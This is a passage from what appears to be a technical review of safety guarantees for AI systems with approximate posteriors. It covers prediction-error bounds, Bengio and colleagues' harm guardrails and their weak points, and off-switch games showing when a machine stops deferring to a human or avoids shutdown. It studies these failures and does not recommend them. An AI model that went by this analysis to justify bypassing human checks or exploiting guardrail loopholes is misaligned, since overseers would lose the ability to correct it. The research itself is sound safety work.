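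In one particular world, rarity of the action and rarity of the world can combine. The ratio that matters is now the deployed policy's probability in that world, divided by the training policy's probability under the whole mixture. Suwandi shows that it splits into two factors:

ratio = (ratio of the two policies) × (posterior probability of the world given h)/(prior probability of the world)

Let Γ be the largest such ratio. The bound on squared error in that world is 0.69 × (√log₂(1/w) + √(Γη))².

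Suppose a client's type has prior probability 1/1,000, with κ = 100 and η = 0.001 as before. If all clients respond identically until the prediction in question, the assistant has no evidence about her type, so its posterior probability equals its prior. The second factor is then 1, Γ is at most 100, and the bound is about 8. If her earlier choices have already identified her type, the second factor is 1,000, Γ is 100,000, and the bound rises to about 120, because an error that affects only this type of client on this plan appears in one training episode in 100,000.

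The two factors multiply whether the rare action or the revealing evidence comes first. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent takes a rare action, then learns which world it is in, and then makes a prediction. Training has seldom reached that history because it requires both the rare action and the rare world.

Suwandi also extends Li and Teng's lower bound. With one fixed pair of simple policies, the extra error can be of order κη × 2ᴷ in infinitely many computable worlds. The bad predictor can itself be computable, although the proof uses a different one for each world and episode length.

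Adding training episodes in which the agent follows the plan it will later use would lower κ, but adding more varied clients would not. If a fraction γ of episodes follow that plan from start to finish, κ is at most 1/γ. Choosing actions at random at every step works poorly, since a particular sequence of 20 yes-or-no actions comes up on average only once in 2²⁰ episodes.

### From wrong predictions to worse plans

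Suppose the total return of an episode lies between 0 and 1. For any policy and any threshold c of at least 1, Suwandi proves that the policy's expected return under the network differs from its expected return under the exact mixture by at most

δ(c) + √(0.35 × c × η)

Here δ(c) is the probability that the policy enters a poorly covered branch, meaning a history and action that it reaches more than c times as often as the training policy did. With η = 0.001 and c = 10, the second term is about 0.06. If the policy has a 2% chance of entering such a branch, the bound is about 0.08. Raising c makes δ(c) smaller and the square root larger, and the bound holds for the c that makes it smallest. The bound can be useful even when κ is infinite, which happens whenever the agent might do something the training policy never did.

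The proof uses a hybrid model that follows the exact mixture until the agent enters a poorly covered branch and follows the network from then on. The hybrid can differ from the exact mixture only if the agent enters such a branch, which happens with probability δ(c). It differs from the network only on well-covered branches, where the KL divergence is at most cη, and Pinsker's inequality converts this bound into the square-root term.

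An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted return loses at most the sum of two such bounds, one for the policy it picks and one for the best policy. Both policies therefore need good coverage. If each bound is 0.08, the loss is at most 0.16.

Suwandi gives an example for each term to show that neither can be removed. In the first, the training data never included a certain action, which always returns 1, and the network predicts 0 for it. The network's excess training loss is zero, but if a policy takes this action with probability q and otherwise gets a return of 0, the network underestimates the policy's return by exactly q.

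In the second case, a safe option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A risky option gives the same reward with probability 0.45, but the network predicts 0.55. If the agent chose the risky option 10% of the time in training, η is only 0.0029 bits. The agent now picks the risky option and loses 0.05 in expected return. The network overestimates the risky option's return by 0.1, and the square-root term with c = 10 is 0.1002, so the bound is almost exact. Halving the prediction error would divide η by about four but the loss by only two, so no general bound on the loss can be proportional to η.

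Prediction error is less likely to change the agent's choice when the best policy is well ahead of the inferior ones. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, the best one beats every inferior one by at least 0.2, and κ is at most 10 for all of them. Then the agent is certain to pick a best policy if η is below 0.0029 bits.

### Why planning finds the optimistic errors

A planner compares many options and takes the one with the highest predicted return, so an overestimate makes an option more likely to be chosen. In Suwandi's clearest example, a plan is a long series of yes-or-no actions, and 20 actions give about a million possible plans. All but one of the plans yield a return of 1 with probability 0.5. The remaining plan yields it with probability 0.25, but the network predicts 0.75.

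If the training actions were random, the exceptional plan would occur about once in a million episodes, and η would be less than a millionth of a bit. An agent that chose plans at random would also almost never encounter the error, but an agent that searches for the best plan chooses the exceptional plan every time and loses 0.25.

An agent can fail to discover that it has underestimated an option, as the assistant that never booked a train did. In Suwandi's version, training always used a safe option that gives a reward with probability 0.5. The network predicts a probability of 0.1 for an untried option whose true probability is 0.9. The agent therefore stays with the safe option and loses 0.4 in expected reward each time, although the network's excess training loss is zero. An overestimate at least leads the agent to try the option and see the result, which is some help if the result is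 reversible.

The planning bound also applies to the average over worlds. In Suwandi's example, two equally likely worlds reward opposite actions, and a tiny prediction error switches the agent from one action to the other. Its average return doesn't change, but its return in one of the worlds falls from 1 to 0. He uses the same example to show the limits of approximate deference to a mentor.

### What a low training loss leaves open

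To apply these theorems, a designer would need to know η and how well training covered the relevant policies, and the training loss gives neither. η is the network's average loss minus the exact mixture's. The mixture's loss is usually unavailable, so a low training loss may only mean that the data are easy to predict.

A learned predictor can also have serious errors that don't show up in its loss on a finite sample. Li and Teng describe a learner that sees only tails in its first m tosses of a fair coin and concludes that heads is impossible. This happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ, but the KL divergence is then infinite, so its expected value is infinite for every sample size. They get a useful average-case guarantee by measuring the approximation with squared error instead of KL divergence.

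Training may be unable to remove some of the excess. If a random bit is always followed by a copy of itself, and the network can't store the first bit, η is at least 1 bit. For a mixture that contains every computable sequence, Suwandi shows that the excess of any single computable predictor grows without limit as sequences get longer, so a fixed η makes sense only for a fixed length.

Records of human decisions can also mislead a predictor, because the human may have known something that the record omits. Suppose a travel agent phoned each client and booked trains only for those who said they loved trains. A network trained on the bookings would learn that clients who get train tickets are happy, and an assistant that planned with this network might book trains for everyone. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) discusses a related mistake,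 the causal delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world, as if an expert had chosen them. Suwandi's assumption excludes such data by requiring the training policy to depend only on the recorded history.

### Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

Researchers can measure η directly when a source is simple enough to compute the exact mixture. In one test that Genewein and colleagues review, the source was a coin whose bias changed at unknown times. Networks came within about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, of the exact Bayesian predictor over 256 tosses. That match is very close on average, but for a group of sources that made up a millionth of the training data, η/w would be about 14,000. The total squared error over 256 steps can't exceed 512 whatever the predictor, so Li and Teng's theorem guarantees nothing for that group, although the network may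 still predict it well.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to try training networks on the output of random programs for a universal machine. They began with a simpler source, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The exact Bayesian method for this source works on sequences of any length. The largest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better.

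For the universal machine, they ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They couldn't compare the networks with the exact mixture, so they used a loose upper limit on the mixture's loss, and all the networks had a loss below that limit. Errors were larger on the output of longer programs. Training on this data also slightly improved the transformers' accuracy on a separate set of algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string.

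Later work supports the match on familiar sources. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer closely tracked the exact mixture on synthetic regression problems, including on which family of functions a problem came from. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites similar earlier evidence, along with departures from Bayes' rule outside the families used in training. Large language models are harder to assess. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so good performance doesn't show whether a model is doing Bayesian inference or using learned shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues mention a test on exchangeable data in which large models' forecasts systematically broke the rule that a Bayesian can't expect new evidence to shift its belief in a particular direction.

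*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to comparing language models with universal predictors. A low prediction loss shows that a network has found regularities in its data, but not that it weights programs by their length as Solomonoff's prior does. The objection is right about what a low loss shows. Li and Teng's theorems require the network's predictions to be close to the mixture's, however the network works internally.

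Getting enough useful training data is a more practical obstacle. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, produced data by passing random strings through networks with random weights. A transformer trained on this data predicted six unfamiliar data sets better than chance and improved with size, but on some of them it did no better than a simple model that uses at most the five preceding symbols.

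Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, compared a fixed universal prior with a second network that learns to propose programs from which the predictor can learn. They looked for five kinds of mathematical sequence. Among 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior, they found only the simplest kind, in which consecutive numbers differ by a constant. With the second network, they found Fibonacci sequences by round 512, and they estimate that drawing from the fixed prior would have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

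Predictors trained with the adaptive method learned to reverse strings from examples with almost 100% accuracy, while those trained on the fixed prior showed little ability to learn new tasks from examples. The adaptively trained predictors also improved much faster at predicting real text, images and audio as computing power grew. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear how the two methods would compare at the scale of current language models.

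This result fits Li and Teng's account, since training does little to teach a network patterns that almost never appear in its data, even if the prior includes them. Adaptive training can make useful patterns more common, but Suwandi notes that it does not by itself add responses to rarely tried actions, which an agent would have to collect separately.

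## Do bounds on the probability of harm survive an approximate posterior?

A guardrail is a separate program that estimates the risk of each action a planner proposes and rejects the action if the risk is too high. It can limit the damage when the planner relies on flawed predictions. A theory of the world is a hypothesis that gives probabilities to both observations and harm. The true risk of an action depends on the true theory, which nobody knows.

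*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a pessimistic rule for estimating risk from a set of theories, assuming one of them is true. A majority vote among the theories may miss a danger that only the true theory predicts, but the highest risk estimate in the set is never below the true risk. With a rich set of theories, however, some theory predicts disaster for almost any action, so the rule has to ignore implausible theories without ever ignoring the true one.

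Their theorems assume a countable list of theories that includes the true one with positive prior probability, which is the realizability assumption.

### When observations are independent

The simpler version of the guarantee covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. In that case, the true theory's posterior converges to 1 with probability one, so from some point on that theory has the highest posterior. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate.

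Suppose the true theory has posterior 0.6 and gives an action a 0.1 probability of harm, for a product of 0.06. A rival theory with posterior 0.3 and harm probability 0.5 has a product of 0.15. The guardrail uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product, so it estimates the risk at 0.5, which is above the true 0.1. When the true theory has the highest posterior, the estimate can't be below the true probability of harm, because a rival with a smaller posterior can have a larger product only if its harm probability is larger.

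Before then, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has posterior 0.2 and harm probability 0.5, for a product of 0.1, and a rival has posterior 0.8 and harm probability 0.2, for a product of 0.16. The rival's product is larger, so the guardrail reports the rival's harm probability of 0.2 when the true risk is 0.5. The theorem doesn't state how many observations are enough, although further assumptions about the theories can give a rate.

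An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees. For example, an assistant that never books a train may never learn which theory about trains is true.

### A floor under the true theory's posterior

The general version doesn't need the posterior to converge. It shows that the evidence is unlikely ever to count heavily against the truth.

Let w be the true theory's current posterior. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z probability p(z), and the posterior-weighted average of all the theories gives it m(z). Bayes' rule changes the posterior to w × p(z)/m(z), so its inverse becomes m(z)/(w × p(z)). The expected value of this inverse, if the true theory generates the observation, is

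Σ p(z) × m(z)/(w × p(z)) = (1/w) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

The sum covers the observations that are possible under the true theory, and their total probability under m is at most 1. The inverse posterior is therefore never expected to rise, which makes it a supermartingale.

For example, if a client takes the train with probability 0.8 under the true theory and 0.4 under its only rival, and each theory has prior 0.5, a train journey raises the true theory's posterior to 0.667, while a flight lowers it to 0.25. The inverses of these posteriors are 1.5 and 4. Under the true theory, the expected inverse is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, which equals the inverse of the prior.

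A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high the inverse of the true theory's posterior can climb. If the theory's prior is 0.01, the inverse starts at 100. It behaves like the price of a share that no one expects to rise. An investor could buy at 100 and plan to sell if the price ever reached 2,000. If the chance of that were above 5%, she would receive more than 100 on average, which is impossible when the price isn't expected to rise. So the chance that the inverse ever reaches 2,000, and the posterior falls to 0.0005, is at most 5%.

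In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This probability covers all steps together, so a longer deployment doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The floor can't be much higher. Suppose one possible first observation has probability 0.05 under the true theory and 1 under its rival, and both theories make identical predictions afterwards. With probability 0.05, the true theory's posterior drops from 0.01 to about 0.000505 and stays there.

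### From the floor to a bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues rank theories by posterior probability, from highest to lowest. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail estimates risk as the highest harm probability under any plausible theory. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least the true risk at every step.

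The table shows an invented example with four theories.

| | Posterior | Fraction of the running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Theory B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Theory C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Theory D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.1, the plausible theories are A and B, and the guardrail's estimate is 0.05. The estimate rises to 0.20 with α = 0.05 and to 0.90 with α = 0.01. The ordinary posterior average is 0.055.

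They also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need a plausible set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by the floor. A floor of 0.0005 multiplies the product by 2,000, so a leading theory with posterior 0.9 and harm probability 0.001 gives a useless bound of 1.8.

A designer must choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. With δ = 0.05, an α of 0.0005 covers the true theory only if its prior is above 0.01. If the prior halves with each extra bit of a theory's length, covering a 20-bit theory requires α below about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

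### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem in which high rewards are dangerous. Each of the ten options, or arms, has ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list specifies which features are worth a point. Each possible list is a theory, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. Each reward is the arm's total points plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

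If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected reward. The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold. An episode also ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail blocks every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

For comparison, one guardrail used the true theory. It nearly eliminated deaths when the threshold was low enough, but not at a threshold of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk cause an explosion with probability 93%. A guardrail that used the posterior average allowed no deaths at low thresholds. At higher ones, it allowed frequent deaths and generally earned less than the guardrail that used the true theory.

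The pessimistic rule's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. With α near 1, it blocked little and deaths were frequent. Rewards rose with the extra risk, then began to fall at the 0.1 threshold because so many episodes ended early. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average. The rule for independent observations, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as cautious as the general rule with a low α.

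The theorem applies to only a small part of this range. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α = 0.1, the plausible set at the first step contains ten of the 1,024 theories, so it includes the true one about 1% of the time.

In a separate test without a guardrail and with a large α, the pessimistic estimate exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The overall rate met the requirement because of less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

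A program can easily update 1,024 probabilities one by one, so this experiment doesn't test an approximate posterior.

### A worked derivation: additive and multiplicative error

Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, and warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. The derivation below gives the conditions an approximation must meet for the guarantee to hold. It uses the earlier prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so the true theory's exact posterior stays at or above 0.0005 with probability at least 95%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the derivation assumes the guardrail checks every theory whose approximate probability reaches a fixed cut-off.

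If each approximate probability can differ from the exact one by up to 0.0005, the approximation may give probability 0 to a true theory whose exact probability is 0.0005. Any positive cut-off then excludes that theory from the set. If it alone predicts a serious harm, the guardrail allows the harmful action, even though the total variation distance from the exact posterior is only 0.0005. If the additive error is at most 0.0004, the true theory keeps a probability of at least 0.0001, so a cut-off of 0.0001 includes it.

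If each approximate probability is within a known factor c of the exact one, the true theory's approximate probability is at least 0.0005/c, so dividing the cut-off by c restores the guarantee. Overestimating a theory's probability may make the guardrail more cautious, but only an underestimate can remove the true theory from the set.

A lower cut-off lets more theories in. Since the approximate probabilities sum to 1, at most 1/cut-off of them can reach it.

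| Known limit on the error | Lowest approximate probability of the true theory | Most theories to check |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| Additive, up to 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Additive, up to 0.0005 | 0 | No limit |
| Within a factor of 2 | 0.00025 | 4,000 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
| KL divergence from exact to approximate, up to 0.01 | about 4 × 10⁻¹³ | about 2.6 trillion |

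As in the earlier example of an unlikely but high-stakes hypothesis, the small KL divergence in the last row allows a large underestimate, by a factor of about 1.3 billion.

The factor c must also be known and hold at every step. The usual checks on Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational and amortized inference don't establish such a factor. For a universal mixture, no program can estimate every posterior to within a fixed factor, for the same reason that no program can compute M.

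Sampling has a similar difficulty. For a 95% chance of finding a theory whose posterior probability is 0.0005, you need about 6,000 independent samples from the exact posterior. Engineers often use an ensemble, a few networks trained from different random starting points, as a rough substitute for posterior samples. Commenters on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that an ensemble of N networks can't rule out probabilities much below 1/N. One recalls that researchers commonly used about four networks. Even if those were perfect samples, they would include this theory only 0.2% of the time.

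### The price of pessimism

Those commenters were discussing Bengio's early sketch of the pessimistic rule in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from February 2024. Several doubted that ensembles were the main obstacle. One commenter considered the theory that an action is harmful whenever a person wouldn't understand it, and argued that its posterior would not be very low, so a guardrail that took every such theory into account would block anything novel. Lowering the cut-off to allow for approximation error makes this problem worse.

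More data may not help, because theories that make the same predictions about the data keep the same relative odds. This can also be an advantage. Suppose one theory defines harm by what happens to a travel assistant's clients, and another by what the complaints log records. Both fit the data equally well while the log is accurate. With a low enough α, the plausible set is very likely to contain both, so the guardrail can reject a first attempt to tamper with the log. Bengio and colleagues make this argument for the exact posterior. An approximation trained only to predict the log could merge the two theories without increasing its loss, which would remove the protection.

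A defender in the LessWrong thread replied that an AI system that sometimes refuses to act could still do useful research, as long as nobody put it in charge of an emergency. But they worried that if it refused everything, its developers would loosen the rule until it became useful. In the derivation above, raising α from 0.0005 to 0.05 would leave no guarantee, since the true theory would need a prior above 1. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce the overcaution.

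### Why training might not produce a dangerous predictor

In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, released a different safety argument for its proposed Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, examines how likely training is to produce a predictor that repeatedly lets harm past its guardrail. The guardrail uses the posterior average instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory.

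LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The guardrail compares that risk with the risk of giving no answer. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.75, and the system would withhold the answer if this increase exceeded the chosen threshold.

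The paper calls a predictor dangerous if its whole deployment behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm too far above the level for a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies both probabilities. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss, and uses two numbers:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights.
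- C is the most by which training multiplies that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, and therefore at most C × R overall. The main part of the argument is the reasons for expecting both C and R to be small.

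The argument for a small C is that the predictor learns from a fixed data set, so training never rewards the consequences of its predictions and it gains nothing from making them come true. LawZero contrasts this with a footballer who wants to forecast a match correctly, so he predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. A commenter on the earlier Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues objects that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model could then act like persistent goals. The theorem covers such accidents only to the extent that C and R already include them.

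The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, which an approximate posterior gives good reason to doubt. A predictor that has dropped the theory that gradual flattery harms vulnerable people may misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason, even if it has no hidden goal. It still counts as dangerous under the paper's definition, so R has to include it.

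An appendix gives a geometric argument for the claim about R, with the caveat that the argument weakens if harmful errors have little effect on the loss. Li and Teng's results show that errors confined to rare worlds can have very little effect. The paper requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, which increases the effect of these errors on the loss. But the minimum applies to harm questions as a group, so a rare kind of harm may still get little weight.

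Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim.

### Safety margins for an approximate predictor

In a separate argument about accuracy, the 2026 paper assumes that as training continues, the predictor's answers approach the exact posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions asked in deployment. The designer can then allow for the remaining error with a margin. If the exact risk must be below 0.01 and the error is at most 0.004, the system should act only when its estimate is below 0.006. If the error could be as large as 0.02, no estimate would be low enough, and the system would always have to abstain.

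Because this margin is additive, it is least useful for rare harms. Suppose releasing an answer raises the exact probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand, which raises the log-odds by 6.9. A predictor with an error of just under 0.001 could output one in a million in both cases, showing no increase. Like the pessimistic rule, a guardrail based on log-odds needs small multiplicative error when probabilities are low.

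The margin also fails on questions where the error exceeds its assumed limit. These may be rare among ordinary questions, but an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may find them. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked how to ensure that such an agent hadn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

The averaging in the 2026 guardrail is another difference between the two papers. If the true theory has posterior 0.0005 and predicts certain harm, it adds only 0.0005 to the average. To guarantee a true risk of at most 1% from the posterior floor alone, the average would have to be below 0.000005. The 2026 paper doesn't claim this kind of protection, and it leaves open whether the exact posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

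Even with exact inference, many individually acceptable answers could together create an unacceptable risk. If 25 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and these increases added together, the risk would rise from 1% to about 11%. The paper therefore assumes separately that the exact posterior's guardrail keeps the total risk within the limit.

Bengio and colleagues reply to the objection that exact inference is intractable by saying, much as in their earlier proposal, that a real system should use wider margins and abstain more often. They add that approximation error doesn't by itself give the predictor a reason to steer the world. This reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, but it doesn't cover a guardrail that underestimates a risk. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse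 or larger agents built around the predictor.

### What more computation would leave unsolved

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio counts it as an advantage that the estimates can converge to the exact posterior with more computation and no more data, so safety could improve as computers become more powerful. More computation can reduce the approximation error, but critics also question the theorem's other assumptions.

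*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls the 2024 result a genuine theorem but argues that nobody can independently verify its realizability assumption. To check that one of the theories describes the world well enough to predict harm, a designer would already need much of the knowledge the guarantee was meant to replace. The note also observes that someone could still turn a safe predictor into an agent by adding other software, whatever is proved about its training.

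*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a predictor may be unable to understand the world without acting in it. For the harm bound, the problem is again missing evidence. If two theories fit the data equally well but disagree about whether an untried action is dangerous, more computation can't show which is right. While both remain plausible, the guardrail has to keep rejecting the action even if it is safe.

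## Does a machine with an approximate posterior still defer to people?

A person who can stop the machine may catch dangers that its risk estimates miss, but only if the machine lets her stop it. The best-known argument that it would let her relies on its uncertainty about what she wants, and therefore on its posterior.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering one action, which is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

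A rational human allows the action only when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0:

gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the expected utility of acting, E[U], is at least 0, the gain is the expected harm avoided, E[max(−U, 0)].

Suppose the travel assistant believes that a non-refundable hotel is worth +1 to its client with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking first raises this to 0.6, because the client would stop a bad booking. The gain of 0.4 is the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

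The gain from deferring can't be negative. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The proof doesn't depend on where the belief came from, so it covers a crude approximation as well as the exact posterior. If the human is rational and fully informed, and asking her loses no utility, approximation error can't make bypassing her look strictly better.

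### How overconfidence removes the reason to ask

Approximation error can still make the gain very small. The table shows the hotel example for several beliefs.

| The assistant's belief | Value of booking | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with probability 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Good with probability 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Good with probability 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
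| Worth exactly 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row is a point estimate with the same mean as the first row. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the mean reward was enough to find the best policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this result assumes the robot can't learn any more about the reward, whereas a human's decision to press the switch is new information.

Asking also takes up the client's time. If this lowers the value of asking by 0.05, an assistant with the exact belief of 0.6 still asks, for a net value of 0.55. An assistant whose approximation puts the probability at 0.97 expects asking to add only 0.03 before the lost time is subtracted, so it books at once. Under the exact belief, booking at once is worth 0.2.

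A posterior that is too narrow can have a much larger effect. If U has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the gain from deferring is 0.083. An approximation with the correct mean but a standard deviation of 0.3 puts the gain at about 0.00003, roughly 2,500 times smaller.

Making the posterior wider than it should be can make a machine less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that sees a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

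### Values that do not come from one belief

The proof takes both averages over the same belief. A trained network might instead estimate the value of acting and the value of asking separately, with a different error in each. If it estimates 0.45 for booking the hotel and 0.40 for asking, instead of 0.2 and 0.6, the assistant books without asking. No belief about U could produce both 0.45 and 0.40, because asking a rational client a free question is never worth less than acting, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

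If neither estimate is off by more than e, the assistant still asks when the true gain from asking is above 2e. This condition is hard to meet when the gain is small. Suppose the exact probability that the hotel is good is 0.99, and the assistant estimates each value from a separate batch of 100 posterior samples. Booking then looks strictly better than asking about 26% of the time.

Using one batch for both estimates prevents this, because the batch represents a coherent belief. However, about 37% of batches contain no sample in which the hotel is bad. The estimated gain from asking is then zero, so any penalty for asking makes the assistant book without asking.

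### When the human makes mistakes

The picture changes if the client sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose she answers correctly with probability q, whether the hotel is good or bad, and the assistant thinks it is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2. Asking is worth

p × q − (1 − p) × (1 − q) = p + q − 1

Booking is worth 2p − 1, so asking is better only when q is greater than p. In this example, the assistant defers only to someone more reliable than it believes itself to be.

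An overconfident approximation can now make the assistant act without asking the client, even when asking is free. With q = 0.8 and an exact belief of 0.6, asking is worth 0.4 and booking is worth 0.2. If the approximate belief is 0.9, the assistant calculates 0.7 for asking and 0.8 for booking, so it books, which is worth 0.2 less than asking under the exact belief.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only when the human is rational. They don't think a machine should always defer, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tension, in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off and one that is too uncertain is inefficient.

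The human may also know less than the machine. For example, an assistant that has learned of an airline strike may want to book an expensive train ticket that its client, who hasn't heard the news, would reject. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the machine has such private information, the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Allowing limited communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the machine defer less.

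### Comparing four approximations

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests how the choice of approximation affects deference. In the game, a human sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot infers her utility function from the list, then implements a new option, keeps the status quo or lets her choose between them.

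They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, and compared four ways of inferring the utility function:

- A point estimate keeps only the most probable function.
- The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around that function, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from it.
- Expectation propagation fits a Gaussian by matching means and covariances.
- Skew-Gaussian inference keeps the posterior's asymmetry and draws samples from it, which takes the most computation.

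The robot with the point estimate never deferred. The other three methods chose each action at fairly similar rates, and the skew-Gaussian method came closest to the optimal decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

The result for the point estimate also follows from their theorem that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes. If communication reduces utility, such a robot doesn't defer even to a rational human. The similarity of the other three methods is weaker evidence, because the simulations drew the human's utility function from the robot's own prior and the robot knew how noisy her choices were. Methods with similar overall frequencies could also disagree about particular humans.

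### Misleading answers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make a machine stop deferring to a human. The human might lie, deceive herself or be misheard. In one example, an assistant called Rob believes that a hotel's value to Alice is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answers are always right.

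Now suppose each answer is wrong with probability ε. Asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is below 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob books without asking. If Rob were more confident that Alice would like the hotel, an even lower error rate would be enough to stop Rob from asking.

The result depends on which mistakes Alice makes. A bad phone line might garble all her answers equally often, but under softmax she makes mistakes often only when the options are close in value. With β = 0.2, Alice would answer wrongly about 6% of the time, yet asking her would still be worth about 40.2. To predict whether an assistant will defer, a designer needs to know how serious the human's mistakes are as well as how frequent.

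Deferring to Alice is also different from learning from her. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never lower its expected utility. But with ε = 2%, Rob would make the booking regardless of her answer. Neth calls an incentive to listen without an incentive to obey "cold comfort".

One reply is that Rob is right to book. With ε = 2%, a rejection has about a 16% chance of being a mistake, and Alice would lose 45 on average if Rob wrongly gave up the hotel but only 5 if he wrongly booked it. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if Rob's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but specifying the right prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

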